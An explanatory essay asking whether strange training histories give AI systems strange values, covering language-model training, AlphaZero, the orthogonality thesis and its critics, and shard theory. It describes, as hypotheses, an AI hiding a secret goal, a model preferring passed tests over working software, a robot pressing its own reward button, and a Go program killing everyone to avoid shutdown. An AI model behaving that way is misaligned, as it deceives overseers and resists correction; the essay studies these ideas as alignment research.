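# Whether unhuman training histories produce unhuman values

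## What the question asks

Developers train an AI system by giving it examples and tasks and adjusting it so that it does better. The system's training history is everything that shaped it in this way, including what it experienced, in what order, and what earned reward. Leading language models now usually spend long stretches of training being rewarded for solving problems in mathematics and programming. No human upbringing resembles that, and some of the resulting systems solve problems in ways that people find strange. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether such a history also produces strange values. Some argue that how a mind thinks and what it pursues are independent, so odd methods are no evidence of odd goals. Others argue that training with rewards builds skills and values together, so a strange history should affect both.

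The disagreement matters because of an argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs it as the claim that current techniques will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training, and that a superintelligent system acting on those drives would create a world that people find worthless. Carlsmith is unsure even of the first step, that training will produce alien drives.

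### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights, in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that outsiders know little about how companies build the most advanced models, so a fully documented family of models is a helpful guide. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one.

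Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A model learns a great deal from this task because predicting text well requires some grasp of whatever produced it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. Pretraining text is less purely human than it used to be. The K2-Horizon team used software to generate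 about ten trillion tokens of pretraining data, including rewritten documents and worked solutions to mathematics problems.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still trains by prediction, but on example conversations and completed tasks. It learns to answer a request, where before it might have continued the document.

In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the quantity that training pushes up as

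$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

Here $q$ is a task from a dataset $D$, $o$ is an output that the model $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ produces for the task, $r(o)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The two main varieties differ in where $r$ comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its score is the reward. AI-generated judgements can replace some of the human ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written a "constitution" setting out the values it intends them to have. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic uses this document to generate example conversations and rankings of responses for training.

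In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, $r$ is a program that checks the outcome, for instance by comparing an answer with a known solution. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at an algebra problem and three reach the right answer. The update favours whatever computations produced those three. A textbook derivation and a bizarre method earn the same reward if both reach the right answer, so strange methods can take hold. If all sixteen attempts fail, the update has nothing to favour. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the technique, says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The rewards therefore act on habits that the model acquired earlier, largely from human text.

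An agent that learns from scratch has no such inheritance. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started their program AlphaZero with random weights and nothing but the rules of the game. It played both sides. For each position the network produced move probabilities $p$ and a predicted result $v$, and a search through possible continuations used both to reach better move probabilities, $\pi$. The end of the game supplied the true result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then reduced

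$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the predicted result toward the actual one, the middle term pulls the network's initial move probabilities toward those produced by the search, and the last keeps the weights small. After four hours of training, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, without having seen any human games.

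### The ingredients of a training history

AlphaZero and a language model differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference matters. It helps to divide a training history into the reward function, the experiences, and their order.

The reward function determines which events earn reward and how much. AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game. A rough human counterpart is the set of innate drives that make food or company rewarding. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for making a future brain-like AI safe. This proposal relies heavily on the reward function.

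Experiences are everything the learner encounters, whether or not reward follows, and they can affect the learner independently of reward. Anthropic trained Claude on documents about its constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave admirably. The documents resembled ordinary pretraining text and contained no demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Claude's behaviour still improved, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

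Developers' training recipes differ most visibly in the order of their stages. The largest K2-Horizon model finished with supervised fine-tuning, after reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that begins with supervised fine-tuning, moves through reasoning, coding and tool use, and ends with RLHF. The order can change the result. When the K2-Horizon team applied mathematics rewards to a late checkpoint of its smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. For two of its larger models, coding training worked better after mathematics training than without it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists a related failure, in which a model that fits its early examples too closely generalises less well from later reinforcement. These findings all concern skills, and order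 might matter more or less for values.

### What "unhuman" means

Writers who call AI "alien" often mean different things. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) find that writers use the word for capabilities, goals and ideas that people were unlikely to think of, and they add internal concepts for which people have no adequate equivalent. A model could be alien in one of these ways and ordinary in the others. "Unhuman" is therefore most useful when it describes one thing at a time and means only that the thing differs from what is found in people.

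We can tell whether a training history is unhuman by looking at the record of how the model was trained. Nothing in a child's education is comparable to what the K2-Horizon team did with its largest model. The team trained separate copies in five fields, including web search and scientific reasoning, and then merged the copies' weights into a single network in a few minutes.

A cognitive method consists of the strategies, concepts and style of reasoning a system uses to solve problems. Testing it means comparing the system's solutions, errors or internal workings with people's. AlphaZero's training history was plainly unhuman, but its method is human in some respects. It rediscovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings and played them often in training, presumably because the rules of chess make them strong. It also searched more selectively than Stockfish, examining 80,000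 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, which Silver and colleagues call arguably more "human-like". The method is still unhuman in other respects, since no person examines 80,000 positions a second.

Values are lasting influences on a system's choices that steer it toward some outcomes over others, and a goal is an outcome it steers toward. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that current AI systems have acquired preferences but no inherent values. Here, an acquired preference still counts as a value if it lasts and steers choices, whatever its origin.

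Neither the reward nor the method reveals what a system values. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does, while its reasons for doing it remain largely unknown. A coding model that passes its tests may be aiming for working software or only for passed tests. Both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the tests are good, so only a situation where they call for different behaviour can show which one the model has. Carlsmith points out that human behaviour also emerges from a tangle of heuristics, so a similar tangle inside a machine does not make its motives alien. He compares such a system to an image classifier, which may sort pictures reliably enough for everyday use even though altered pictures that would fool no person can fool it.

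Crossing method with values gives four cases.

| | Human values | Unhuman values |
|---|---|---|
| **Human method** | A tutoring model works out 347 × 28 the way schools teach it, so that a pupil will understand. | A model plans in plain English how to turn as much of the world as possible into paperclips. |
| **Unhuman method** | Stockfish examines 70 million positions a second in order to win at chess. | A model reasons in a shorthand nobody can read and steers toward patterns of symbols that nobody cares about. |

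Stockfish is a real program, so its cell is not empty. But its programmers chose what it pursues, so it doesn't show where training tends to put a system. The paperclip planner has a loose real counterpart, but it comes from what a model wrote about its goals, which is weak evidence of what the model values. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded any such goal, and suggest that the model borrowed it from familiar stories about AI.

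### One history with two effects

Suppose that unhuman methods and unhuman values did turn up together. A correlation between two things suggests that one causes the other or that they share a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (1999) gives the example of two geysers a mile apart that erupt irregularly but almost always at the same moment. One would suspect a common source. The proposed common source here is the training history:

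**cognitive method ← training history → values**

In this picture, method and values have no logical connection, but they are still correlated because both depend on training history. In a hypothetical population of 100 systems, half have an unhuman history, and each of these has an 80% chance of an unhuman method and, independently, a 60% chance of unhuman values. The other half have a humanlike history, and their chances are 20% and 10%.

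| History | Both unhuman | Only method unhuman | Only values unhuman | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhuman (50 systems) | 24 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Humanlike (50 systems) | 1 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| All 100 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 40 |

Every combination of human or unhuman methods and human or unhuman values occurs among the 100 systems. But 25 of the 50 systems with unhuman methods have unhuman values, compared with 10 of the 50 with human methods. Since 35 of the 100 systems have unhuman values, an observer who learned only that a system had unhuman methods should raise the probability that it had unhuman values from 35% to 50%.

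The correlation disappears among systems that share a history. In the first row, 60% have unhuman values whether their methods are human or not. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach said that the common cause in such cases "screens off" one effect from the other. If $C$ is the unhuman history, $A$ the unhuman method and $B$ the unhuman values, then $\Pr(A \,\&\, B \mid C) = \Pr(A \mid C)\,\Pr(B \mid C)$ in the notation of the encyclopedia's later entry, and the same holds when $C$ is absent. Someone who already knows how a system was trained would then learn nothing about its values from its methods.

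Real training could differ from this picture in two ways. First, methods and values might come from different parts of training. If verifiable rewards mostly shape methods and human text mostly shapes values, a developer could change one without changing the other. Second, a model's methods might influence its values. Carlsmith argues that a model that learns human concepts such as honesty early in training is more likely to develop motives built from those concepts. On that view, a model with unhuman concepts would be more likely to acquire unhuman goals, and its methods would be evidence about its values even to someone who knew its whole training history.

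### The two positions as predictions

The independence position draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, a mind could have more or less any final goal at more or less any level of intelligence. This thesis is consistent with the invented population, where all four combinations occur, because it only concerns what is possible in principle. To disagree with the other side about trained systems, proponents of independence must also predict that unhuman values are about as common among systems with unhuman methods as among systems with human methods.

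The rival position, whose best-known version is shard theory, predicts coupling. Among trained systems, method and values should both be human, or both be unhuman, more often than by chance. A few exceptions would not refute this, just as the 35 mixed cases above do not remove the correlation.

The most informative experiment would start from copies of one model, change a single ingredient of training, and measure methods and values separately in situations that the training did not cover. If the copies that come to reason strangely also make strange choices, that would favour coupling between methods and values, while unchanged choices would favour independence, at least for that ingredient. Comparing finished models from different companies is easier but much less informative, because most of them have gone through roughly the same stages of training. Even if training shapes both methods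 and values, such similar histories would leave hardly any correlation between the two to find.

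## The argument that method and goals are independent

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) introduced the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, describing intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step toward something else. According to the thesis, an agent could exist with nearly any combination of intelligence and final goals.

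The thesis covers "more or less" any level of intelligence and any final goal because there are a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals. A goal may also have to connect with an agent's decision-making before it counts as the agent's goal, and that takes some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and badly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

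Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning and so count as intelligent under his definition.

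The thesis draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, an agent could learn any number of facts without acquiring a new final goal. But Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might never form those beliefs, despite being extremely intelligent. Or it might pursue some goal effectively with a design so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

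Yudkowsky gives a more concrete argument in *Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose aliens credibly promised people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble planning to make a lot of paperclips, since how many a plan would yield is a factual question. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same question, so its odd desire need not make it a worse planner.

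### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent. He then defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He informally defines an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

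Armstrong begins with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser, could be given a reward for any goal whose achievement can be measured, and it would pursue that reward as well as any agent could. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an equally powerful being that wants the goal achieved and designs a practical agent to achieve it. Anyone who thinks no such agent could exist must also think that this designer would fail and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could produce the agent.

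Not every goal can be turned into a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward number cannot represent some attitudes to risk, or goals that treat some outcomes as incomparable. Yudkowsky argues that a computable version of AIXI can only pursue goals about its own sensory data, including the reward signal, and would be hard to redesign to pursue a goal such as making diamonds. These limits rule out some goals but still allow many strange ones.

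Armstrong next considers human-level AIs that people might build. Some designs include a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, which programmers could simply replace. For other designs, he points to the range of human motives, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. He argues that people who can build a human-level AI could probably build one with any goal a human has ever had. Developers could then use rewards to push such goals further. They could also combine two programs so that one threatens the other, as a gunman threatens a hostage. A hostage can apply real ability to someone else's aims without becoming less intelligent.

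Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable for superhuman systems, because whatever process creates them might lead to only a few goals. He replies that a builder with some goal would try to give the new system the same goal, and every such attempt would have to fail for goals to converge. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal, and the pair would pursue that goal with superhuman skill. He concedes that these arguments work less well against the weaker claim that some kinds of goal are out of reach.

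Someone who thinks that training history shapes values could accept nearly all of this. Armstrong's argument requires only that some pattern of reinforcement would produce a given goal. Each goal could still require its own kind of history, and that history could also affect how the system thinks.

### A goal that programmers can swap

A game-playing program illustrates Armstrong's point about replaceable goals. Suppose the program can choose move A, B or C, and its opponent has two possible replies to each. An evaluation function scores the six resulting positions, with positive numbers meaning that the program is ahead. The search assumes the opponent will make the reply that is worse for the program, so it rates each move by the lower of its two scores and picks the move with the highest rating.

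To make the program play to lose, a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the evaluation and changes nothing else.

| Move | Scores after the two replies | Rating when playing to win | Flipped scores | Rating when playing to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5, −9 | −9 | −5, +9 | −5 |
| B | +3, +1 | **+1** | −3, −1 | −3 |
| C | −1, −4 | −4 | +1, +4 | **+1** |

The program now picks C instead of B, but it looks ahead as well as it did before. Move A could lead to the program's worst deficit, −9, but the search rejects it because an opponent who was also trying to lose would choose the reply that leaves the program five points ahead.

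WorstFish, a bot on the chess site Lichess, is a real program much like this. It uses the Stockfish engine to find the worst possible moves, spending up to a tenth of a second on each legal move. The challenge on its profile is to try to lose to it.

The same separation exists in any planner with a model of the world, a procedure for comparing plans and a rule for scoring outcomes. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) explains why developers often build something else. Planning afresh at every step takes an enormous amount of computation, so they train a network to directly output good actions, or estimates of how good actions are, which takes much less. But what the network learns for one reward function may be useless for another. AlphaZero falls in between, since its search procedure is separate but the network guiding the search has been trained to win.

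*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a network that learned from rewards to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The network plans several moves ahead, although nobody programmed it to. It contains grids of numbers, called channels, that match the board. Many of these are path channels, which mark where a box or the player will move in a given direction. The learned weights extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and cut a path back when it hits an obstacle. Erasing what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 41.3% drop in the share of puzzles solved, compared with a 10.5% drop for the 37 channels that did not hold paths.

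In this network, the weights that construct plans also encode the goal of moving boxes to the targets, so there is no obvious way to reverse the goal by flipping a sign. An engineer who wanted the network to keep boxes away from the targets would probably have to change how it plans. It was easier to change the network's skill without changing its goal. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong.

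### Three claims under one name

People use "orthogonality" for at least three different claims, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. | A feasible goal that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| The pairings are uncorrelated in practice. | Certain goals turning up more often in some kinds of system than in others |
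| Designers can choose the pairing. | Goals that developers cannot instil whatever they try |

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people in the effective altruism movement often start with the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, then treat it as a claim that the two are uncorrelated. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are tiny, and some people may have read "no relationship" as "no logical connection", but the results suggest that the thesis's name is confusing.

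Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could in principle have almost any goal. In a footnote he denies that this would make it easy in practice to give it some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. He also thinks a mind's goals are related to its origins. An intelligent alien would be a product of evolution, he reasons, so it would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, and a social alien might also care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, so its motives could be far less human than an alien's. Bostrom expects that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, would be easier to create than one with human values. But he thinks a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives.

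All of these predictions rely on a mind's history as evidence about what it wants. How they apply to language models is unclear, because these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing but did not evolve and are not copies of anyone's brain.

Bostrom's thesis also concerns how intelligent a system is, not how it thinks. Armstrong says explicitly that what matters to him is whether an agent can achieve its goals, whatever its inner process. Suppose two systems prove theorems equally well, one with textbook arguments and the other in a shorthand that nobody can read. They have the same level of intelligence in that field, so the thesis has no bearing on whether the second is more likely to have strange values. A defender of independence could propose a broader thesis, that any method can serve any goal, though this too would only be about what is possible. The flipped evaluation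 supports the broader thesis for tree search, but the Sokoban network suggests that some methods have a goal built into them.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two forms of orthogonality. The weak form is that an agent with any given goal could exist. The strong form is that such an agent need not be any more complicated or difficult to create than the goal itself requires. He describes both as claims about the whole space of possible designs and does not expect them to hold for every architecture or every way of constructing an agent. Training a network with rewards is one such way, so even if the strong form is true, method and goals could still be linked in trained systems.

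The thesis does support the more modest conclusion, drawn in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), that training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Armstrong likewise thinks the thesis is mainly useful to AI designers as a warning to work carefully on goals.

Whether designers can choose a system's goals is a separate, practical question. Yudkowsky reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant chance that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems with limited computing power. One possible reason is that retraining may be able to supervise only goals that concern the system's own sensory data. Designers might then be unable to choose goals that respect human beings.

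### Whether intelligence would correct a foolish goal

Many people doubt that a brilliant mind could devote itself to making paperclips, because they think it would notice that the goal was pointless. Müller and Cannon (2021) develop this doubt in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* by distinguishing two meanings of "intelligence". They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has been given. But they argue that people who worry about superintelligence usually imagine a human-like general intelligence. This includes the ability to question a goal, as an adult playing chess with a small child may do on realising that winning is not the point.

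Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to think broadly enough to threaten humanity should also be able to reconsider its goal. Their example is a vastly improved Go program. Those who fear such a system suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

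In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider this thought but would have no reason to accept it. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and its standard is the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its goal. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but only because switching would save paperclips.

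This is a good reply for an agent with one clear final goal, but it is less convincing for a mind without one. Häggström says people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, and that some try one aim after another until something suits them. A trained network with many competing drives might be similar. Its values could then change as it reflected on them, and its way of thinking could affect what they became.

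Moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinions, raises a further difficulty, which *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) calls the "motivating belief objection". If understanding a moral fact makes an agent want to act on it, and greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, then a sufficiently intelligent agent would become moral. Bostrom suggests that other desires could override such beliefs, but a committed realist would probably disagree, since moral beliefs might be the strongest motives. His suggestion that high intelligence need not bring true moral beliefs is harder to dismiss, because an agent can be very good at getting what it wants without them.

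Häggström notes that the objection works only if moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if all three are true, the outcome might not be safe for people. If morality required producing as much pleasure as possible from every kilogram of matter, a superintelligence might have to turn human bodies into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

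If every sufficiently intelligent mind discovered the same morality, that would be a serious problem for Bostrom, but it would not support the claim that method and goals are coupled. Minds that think in strange ways would end up with the same values as minds that think in familiar ways.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

The researcher Jessica Taylor takes a middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. Taylor grants that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and doubts that all intelligent minds would converge on one goal. But Taylor rejects the strong form of orthogonality, arguing that as agents become more intelligent, their values tend to change.

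Taylor argues that a goal depends on concepts of what exists. An agent that learns better physics may replace its old concepts and find no satisfactory way to translate its old goals into the new ones. "Paperclip" is a natural category for a mind about as intelligent as a person, but may be awkward for one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor adds that a goal is simpler to specify if it reuses structures the mind already thinks with, so a goal's simplicity depends on the mind's style of thought as well as its intelligence. If training produces simpler goals more readily, that would be one reason for a model's concepts to influence its motives, as Carlsmith thinks they do.

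Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to exactly the same behaviour. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability it gives to a state of the world $w$ and $U(a,w)$ is how much it values the result of the action in that state. Suppose that someone gives rain a probability of 1/2 and values carrying an umbrella at 8 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry. The expected value is 3. Someone else gives rain a probability of 2/3 but values everything that happens in the rain half as much, which makes the umbrella worth 4. The expected value is then 2. If leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0, both people carry it. In fact they will agree on every choice of this kind, because the second person's totals are always two-thirds of the first's.

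Taylor concludes that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too, but considers this one of the weaker arguments. The argument shows that an observer cannot always tell an agent's beliefs from its values by watching its behaviour. The agent could still have separate parts for them, as the game-playing program does.

A commenter on the post replied that the weak form of orthogonality still holds, meaning that any coherent goal whose concepts closely match reality should be achievable for an arbitrarily intelligent agent through some course of learning. That seems right, but it shows only that such combinations are possible, and Taylor is mainly concerned with which combinations are likely. Nobody knows how strong the relationship is. On a scale where 90 degrees means full independence, Taylor guessed about 3 degrees and the commenter about 60, though Taylor admitted that it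 was unclear what the number measured.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises the related objection that what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its knowledge reflects its values from the start. A defender of orthogonality can answer that this is true of evolved creatures, and that a planner with separate parts has no such history. But many trained networks are more like the animal than the planner. As *Orthogonality is expensive* explains, a network trained on only one reward function learns information relevant to that reward and ignores the rest.

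## The argument that reinforcement builds skills and values together

### Shard theory

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), by the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, proposes that human values are influences on decisions, which past rewards create and particular situations activate. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. In one of their examples, someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to see the friend. An occasion like this, when reward changes a learner, is a reinforcement event. Many similar events build a shard that influences later decisions about friends.

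The theory rests on three assumptions about the brain, which Pope discussed in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. The first is that the cortex starts life with little built-in knowledge. Genes determine the brain's layout and wire in simple behaviour such as flinching from pain, but nothing as complicated as an understanding of language. The second is that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and learns from its errors, much as a language model does in pretraining. This is how a child builds a model of the world. The third is that the brain learns from reward. Simple inborn circuits respond to things like sugar and strengthen the thoughts and actions that came just before. Other things can then become rewarding by association. If a trainer always makes the same sound before giving a dog a treat, the sound eventually works as a reward by itself.

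Pope expects genes to account for roughly half of the variation in most traits, but in this theory they mostly affect values indirectly. For example, a child whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably come to love sweets, although no gene specifies a love of ice cream. Some critics think human values are too heritable for this explanation to work.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. At first the baby waves its arms and happens to get some juice into its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the brain activity that came just before it, including the link between seeing a juice pouch and reaching out. The baby is then more likely to grab the next pouch it sees. This is little more than a reflex, and the baby doesn't have to expect juice for it to happen.

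The reflex fails when the pouch is behind the baby or across the room. If turning around or crawling leads to juice, the reward strengthens those actions too, each in the situation where it worked. The baby also learns through prediction that pouches still exist when out of sight and that its parents keep them in the kitchen. It can then imagine where juice might be and go there. When that works, the reward strengthens the thoughts that produced the plan, including the tendency to prefer plans that end with juice. An older child can look for juice in a kitchen it has never seen, which none of its original reflexes could have achieved.

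The child comes to want juice, even though the reward came from a circuit in its brain, because reward can only strengthen thoughts that the child has. When the sugar arrived, the child was thinking about the pouch and the juice. It had no concept of a reward circuit, so it had no plan to activate the circuit that the reward could strengthen. By the time the child learns some neuroscience, it already cares about juice, friends and toys, and those concerns will determine how it judges any plan to stimulate its brain directly.

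Adults do care about pleasure to some extent. Turner suspects that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This is consistent with the theory, because people can notice that something feels good and act on that thought, and a reward will then strengthen that thought like any other.

### Reward is not the optimization target

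Turner makes the same argument about AI systems, claiming that reward is not the optimization target. Reward changes how an agent makes decisions, and the agent may end up pursuing something other than reward. Many researchers had described reinforcement learning as producing agents that try to get as much reward as possible. Turner thinks this confuses what training does to an agent with what the agent is trying to do.

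Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising trash, gripping it and finding the bin. The robot later discovers what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would put no trash in the bin. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would strengthen its tendency to press it again and leave less time for tidying. Turner thinks many people avoid addictive drugs for similar reasons. The argument would fail if the robot had pressed the button by accident early on, before it cared about trash, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of its reach until it can foresee the consequences.

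The mathematics of a common training method, the policy gradient, shows what reward does. The aim is to increase the average reward $J$. The method estimates which small changes to the weights $\theta$ would do so:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $R$ is the total reward for the attempt. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which changing the weights would increase a quantity fastest. After a single attempt with one action $a$, the update is

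$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

Take a model that can give only two responses, A and B. It has one adjustable number for each, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, which we can call its propensities. The probability of A is

$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

Both propensities start at 0, so the model has a 50% chance of choosing each response. It chooses A and receives a reward of 1. For this formula, the slope of $\log \pi(A)$ is $1 - \pi(A) = 0.5$ with respect to $\theta_A$ and $-\pi(B) = -0.5$ with respect to $\theta_B$. With a learning rate of 0.5, $\theta_A$ changes by $0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and $\theta_B$ changes by $0.5 \times 1 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$.

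| | Propensity before | Propensity after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (chosen, reward 1) | 0 | +0.25 | 50% | about 62% |
| Response B | 0 | −0.25 | 50% | about 38% |

If the model chose A again and received the same reward, the probability of A would rise to about 71%. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing.

The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier, so the model does not have to perceive, predict or have any concept of it. In a real network, each weight also contributes to behaviour in many other situations, so rewarding one response can change others. What the network has already learned affects how they change. Turner gives the example of someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. That person may learn to run from large furry animals in general.

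The calculation shows that a model can learn from reward without pursuing it, but does not rule out a model that pursues reward, since a model that chose A because it expected a reward would get exactly the same update. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* therefore narrows Turner's claim to one that follows from the mathematics, that current training methods do not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function. Turner's further prediction that reward will not be a trained system's main goal is empirical, and Turner has become less confident of it because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement begins.

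Another objection is that training favours whatever earns the most reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that training equally favours agents that want anything else that always comes with reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then it earns the same reward whether it wants reward, the goal or red objects. This reply is weaker for a system trained on many different tasks, because few things besides reward itself are common to solving mazes, writing sonnets and writing computer programs.

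### From shards to coupling

Shard theory suggests an argument that strange methods and strange values should occur together.

1. A reinforcement event strengthens the computations that led to the reward.
2. These computations include a way of acting and a pull toward what the action achieved. The child gets better at finding juice and also more inclined to look for it.
3. A learner's history determines which computations reward strengthens, because it determines what the learner encounters, what it tries and what earns reward.
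4. An unusual history will therefore tend to strengthen unusual ways of acting and unusual pulls.
5. So among trained systems, unhuman methods and unhuman values should tend to occur together.

A coding model might earn reward whenever a test program reports zero failures, without ever meeting the people who use its software or having to maintain its own code. It might become very good at working backward from the test report to whatever code would produce it, a method that could look bizarre to a human programmer. The same rewards might also give it a lasting preference for reports with no failures, whether or not the software is useful. A human programmer who learned the trade from colleagues and customers would probably use a more familiar method and care more about whether the software worked.

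This argument is an inference from shard theory. Pope and Turner's original post is about human values and deliberately leaves AI alignment aside. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* applies the theory to artificial agents as well as people. Udell hopes developers can give an AI some shards for human values, but expects these to come with many "random alien nonsense shards". Udell also thinks the theory will probably turn out to be wrong, as most new research programmes do, and presents it as a proposal to test.

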